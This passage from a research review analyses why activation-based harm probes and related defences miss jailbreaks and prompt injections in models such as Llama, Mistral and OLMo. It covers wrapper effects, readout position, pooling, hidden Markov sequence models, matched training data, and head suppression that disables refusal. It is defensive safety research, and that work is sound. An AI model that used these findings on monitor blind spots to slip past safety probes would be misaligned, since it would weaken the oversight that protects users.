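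Other work suggests that part of the signal survives a successful jailbreak. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. Some heads, concentrated in early layers, contributed strongly on plain harmful requests and weakly under attack, while others, in the middle layers, contributed more under attack than on the plain requests. Suppressing eight of the early heads raised the share of normally refused requests that the model answered from 0% to over 95%.

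Yin and colleagues traced the suppression of the early heads to the tokens of the attack template. This suggests that the template causes the suppression, but it doesn't separate the effect of the words' meaning from the effects of their added length and their position between the request and the readout. Their refusal direction also comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it may partly measure harm.

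### Wrong cue or moved representation

A wrapper changes a linear probe's score, w·h + b, by changing the activation h. According to the shortcut account, the weights w partly measure length, phrasing or layout, which the wrapper changes. According to the representation account, w measures harm reasonably well in plain prompts, but the wrapper moves the activation so that harm no longer shows up along w. Both lead to the same lower score, so you can't distinguish them by miss rate alone.

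The two accounts predict different scores for benign requests in the same wrapper. If the probe reacts to a property of the wrapper, benign scores should fall along with harmful ones. If the wrapper hides harm, as the representation account holds, only harmful scores should fall. The crossed test in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* favours the representation account, because wrapping lowered harmful scores and slightly raised benign ones. The test used a tree-based classifier on attention values, which responds less simply to a change in its inputs than a linear probe does, so the test should be repeated with an activation probe.

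The most direct way to estimate how much these variables explain would be to test the probe on each request in plain form, inside a real jailbreak template, and inside harmless text with the same token count, markup and request position as the template. In *Before the Last Token*, the Llama probe missed 5.0% of the plain requests and 27.8% of those in jailbreak templates, a difference of 22.8 points. If it missed 10% in the harmless text, length, formatting and position would explain 5 of those points, and the template's content would explain the other 17.8. If it missed 25%, those three variables would explain 20 points. The paper doesn't include the harmless-text condition, so its data fit either outcome.

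Retraining would then show which kind of repair works. One probe would train on plain requests and on requests embedded in neutral text of many lengths and layouts, without any jailbreaks. Another would train on real wrappers from other attack families, with harmful and benign requests in each. Both would be tested on a family that neither had seen. If the probe trained on neutral text recovers most of the misses, nuisance variables were the main cause, whether through a learned cue or unfamiliar lengths. If only the probe trained on other wrappers recovers them, the wrappers shift the activations of harmful requests in a shared way that plain data doesn't reveal. If neither does, a probe trained on the new family would show whether any usable signal remains at that token.

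### Errors that a different readout repairs

Many misses disappear when the developer changes only how the probe reads the prompt. In the Gemini study, the clearest case, replacing the attention average with a maximum at test time eliminated the misses on long attacks but caused many more false alarms. The activations and training data stayed the same, so dilution by length explains almost all of those misses.

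Readout position has large but inconsistent effects. When Fomin moved the readout on Llama from the end-of-turn marker to the last template token, detection on the left-out HarmBench dataset rose from 42.8% to 65.0%, and accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 78.6% to 85.7%. But detection on LLMail fell from 71.4% to 29.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.9%. Readout position therefore explains many of the HarmBench misses, but neither position was better on every dataset.

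In David and Fomin's tests on Llama without a suffix, pooling over all tokens raised the average AUC on left-out datasets from about 90 to between 92.0 and 93.4, depending on the pooling method. Part of this gain probably comes from correcting position effects, but the pooled probes also have more parameters and were trained differently.

The largest repair of jailbreak misses comes from *Before the Last Token*. Taking the highest token score flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest question. With Llama, those questions had an average maximum of 0.998 and an average final-token score of 0.229, so high scores in the middle of a prompt are common and mean little by themselves. The study then tried a model of the whole sequence. It compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers, z_t, and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved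 states. One model learned from harmful training prompts and the other from benign ones. The score is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z_1, …, z_T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the user's message. Dividing by T keeps the score from growing automatically with length. The training prompts were the same plain ones as before, and the threshold came from them as well.

| Model | Final-token probe: wrapped requests caught | Final-token probe: XSTest flagged | Sequence model: wrapped requests caught | Sequence model: XSTest flagged |
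| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe missed, without having seen a jailbreak in training. This is strong evidence that wrappers do not erase the difference between harmful and benign prompts. It is weaker evidence that the model detects the wrapped request, because the only benign test prompts are short questions. A jailbreak template might resemble harmful training prompts more than benign ones, regardless of the request it contains. Testing the model on benign requests in the same templates would settle this.

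### Misses that remain

If shortcuts caused most misses, removing them from the training data should improve detection in unfamiliar settings. Kale and Vishwanath come closest to testing this with their prompt-injection probes, which they trained on two simulated applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested on two others. The table shows median results over six models for the same classifier with and without the matched examples, which include clean twins and harmless look-alikes.

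| Result in new applications | Standard training data | With matched examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twins flagged | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 81% | 10% |
| AUC, attacks against clean twins | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the training applications | 69% | 82% |

Removing the cues eliminated most false alarms but hardly changed how well the probe ranked attacks above their twins. Plain-text attacks became harder to catch at the default threshold because scores were lower overall. The gain in the last row also depends on the threshold. With a threshold set on each new application's normal traffic, the matched examples didn't help, and a standard probe with a different training recipe flagged more of the successful attacks, 87% against 74%. In these tests, position and formatting cues explain the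 false alarms much better than the misses. AgentDojo is one benchmark, and harmfulness probes may behave differently.

Harmfulness probes also miss some attacks for reasons other than length. The rolling-means probe in the Gemini study did well on long attacks but missed 42% of requests rewritten as stories, and even an attention probe trained on long prompts missed more than a third of the stories. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The highest score among the attacked prompts was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so a small correction for length or format would hardly have helped.

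*Measuring the Wrong Thing* breaks down the misses in a test of 100 wrapped harmful requests on Llama, where 27 of the attacks succeeded. A filter with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate let 23 of the 27 through. The paper attributes 53% of this leakage to misses that existed before wrapping, 23% to the wrapper's general effect on scores, and 24% to the score's tendency to rank successful attacks below failed ones. By this estimate, correcting for the wrapper's general effect would address about a quarter of the leaks, and that effect includes the wrapper's meaning as well as its length and layout. The percentages are based on only 23 prompts, and at a 10% false-alarm rate the share from ranking rises to 53%.

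Among the wrapped requests, successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones, and the score had an AUC of only 0.220 for predicting which attacks would succeed. This fits the representation account, since a wrapper that keeps the model from representing a request as harmful would both lower the score and make the model answer. But the plain requests showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. The model apparently represents some requests as harmless in any form, and controlling for length or format would not help a probe catch those.

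### Probes that generalise

Several probes now generalise fairly well as measured by AUC. With the malicious-or-benign suffix, David and Fomin's single-position probes had an average AUC of 93.6 on Llama, 94.7 on Qwen and 94.9 on Gemma across nine left-out datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, detection averaged only 51%, 35% and 42%. It also varied widely by dataset, and on Llama the probe caught 94.4% of AdvBench but 30.5% of deepset. On Qwen, the AUC for Mosscap was 90.2 but detection was 0.5%, so a probe can rank an unfamiliar attack type well and still miss nearly all of it at a strict threshold.

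Attack examples may not be necessary in training, at least for defences that change the model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects a small set of attention heads and scales their outputs so that the model refuses attacks. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when its training also included human-written and automatically optimised jailbreaks. Both versions refused about 10% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test. The method isn't a probe, but the result suggests that wrapped requests share enough with plain ones for a defence trained on plain requests to work. This agrees with the sequence model's results and with Yin and colleagues' finding that some heads keep responding during a successful attack.

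Depth may affect whether a probe learns something that transfers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether probes for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply to make it continue, still worked on new templates. It counted only cases where the reply was harmful. Three of the seven models passed, with detection rates of 100%, 75% and 61%. The rates were 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper counts the other two models as failures, but their detection rates are undefined because none of the new templates produced a harmful reply from them.

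Probes that read layer 4 or later generalised to new templates, while those at layer 2 or earlier didn't. The shortcut account would predict the early-layer failures, because activations there still mostly reflect the words themselves, so a probe would learn the wording of the training templates. But each rate comes from at most five templates, and the models differ in more than the layer their probe reads. Testing probes at several depths in one model on the same new templates would separate the effect of depth from that of the model.
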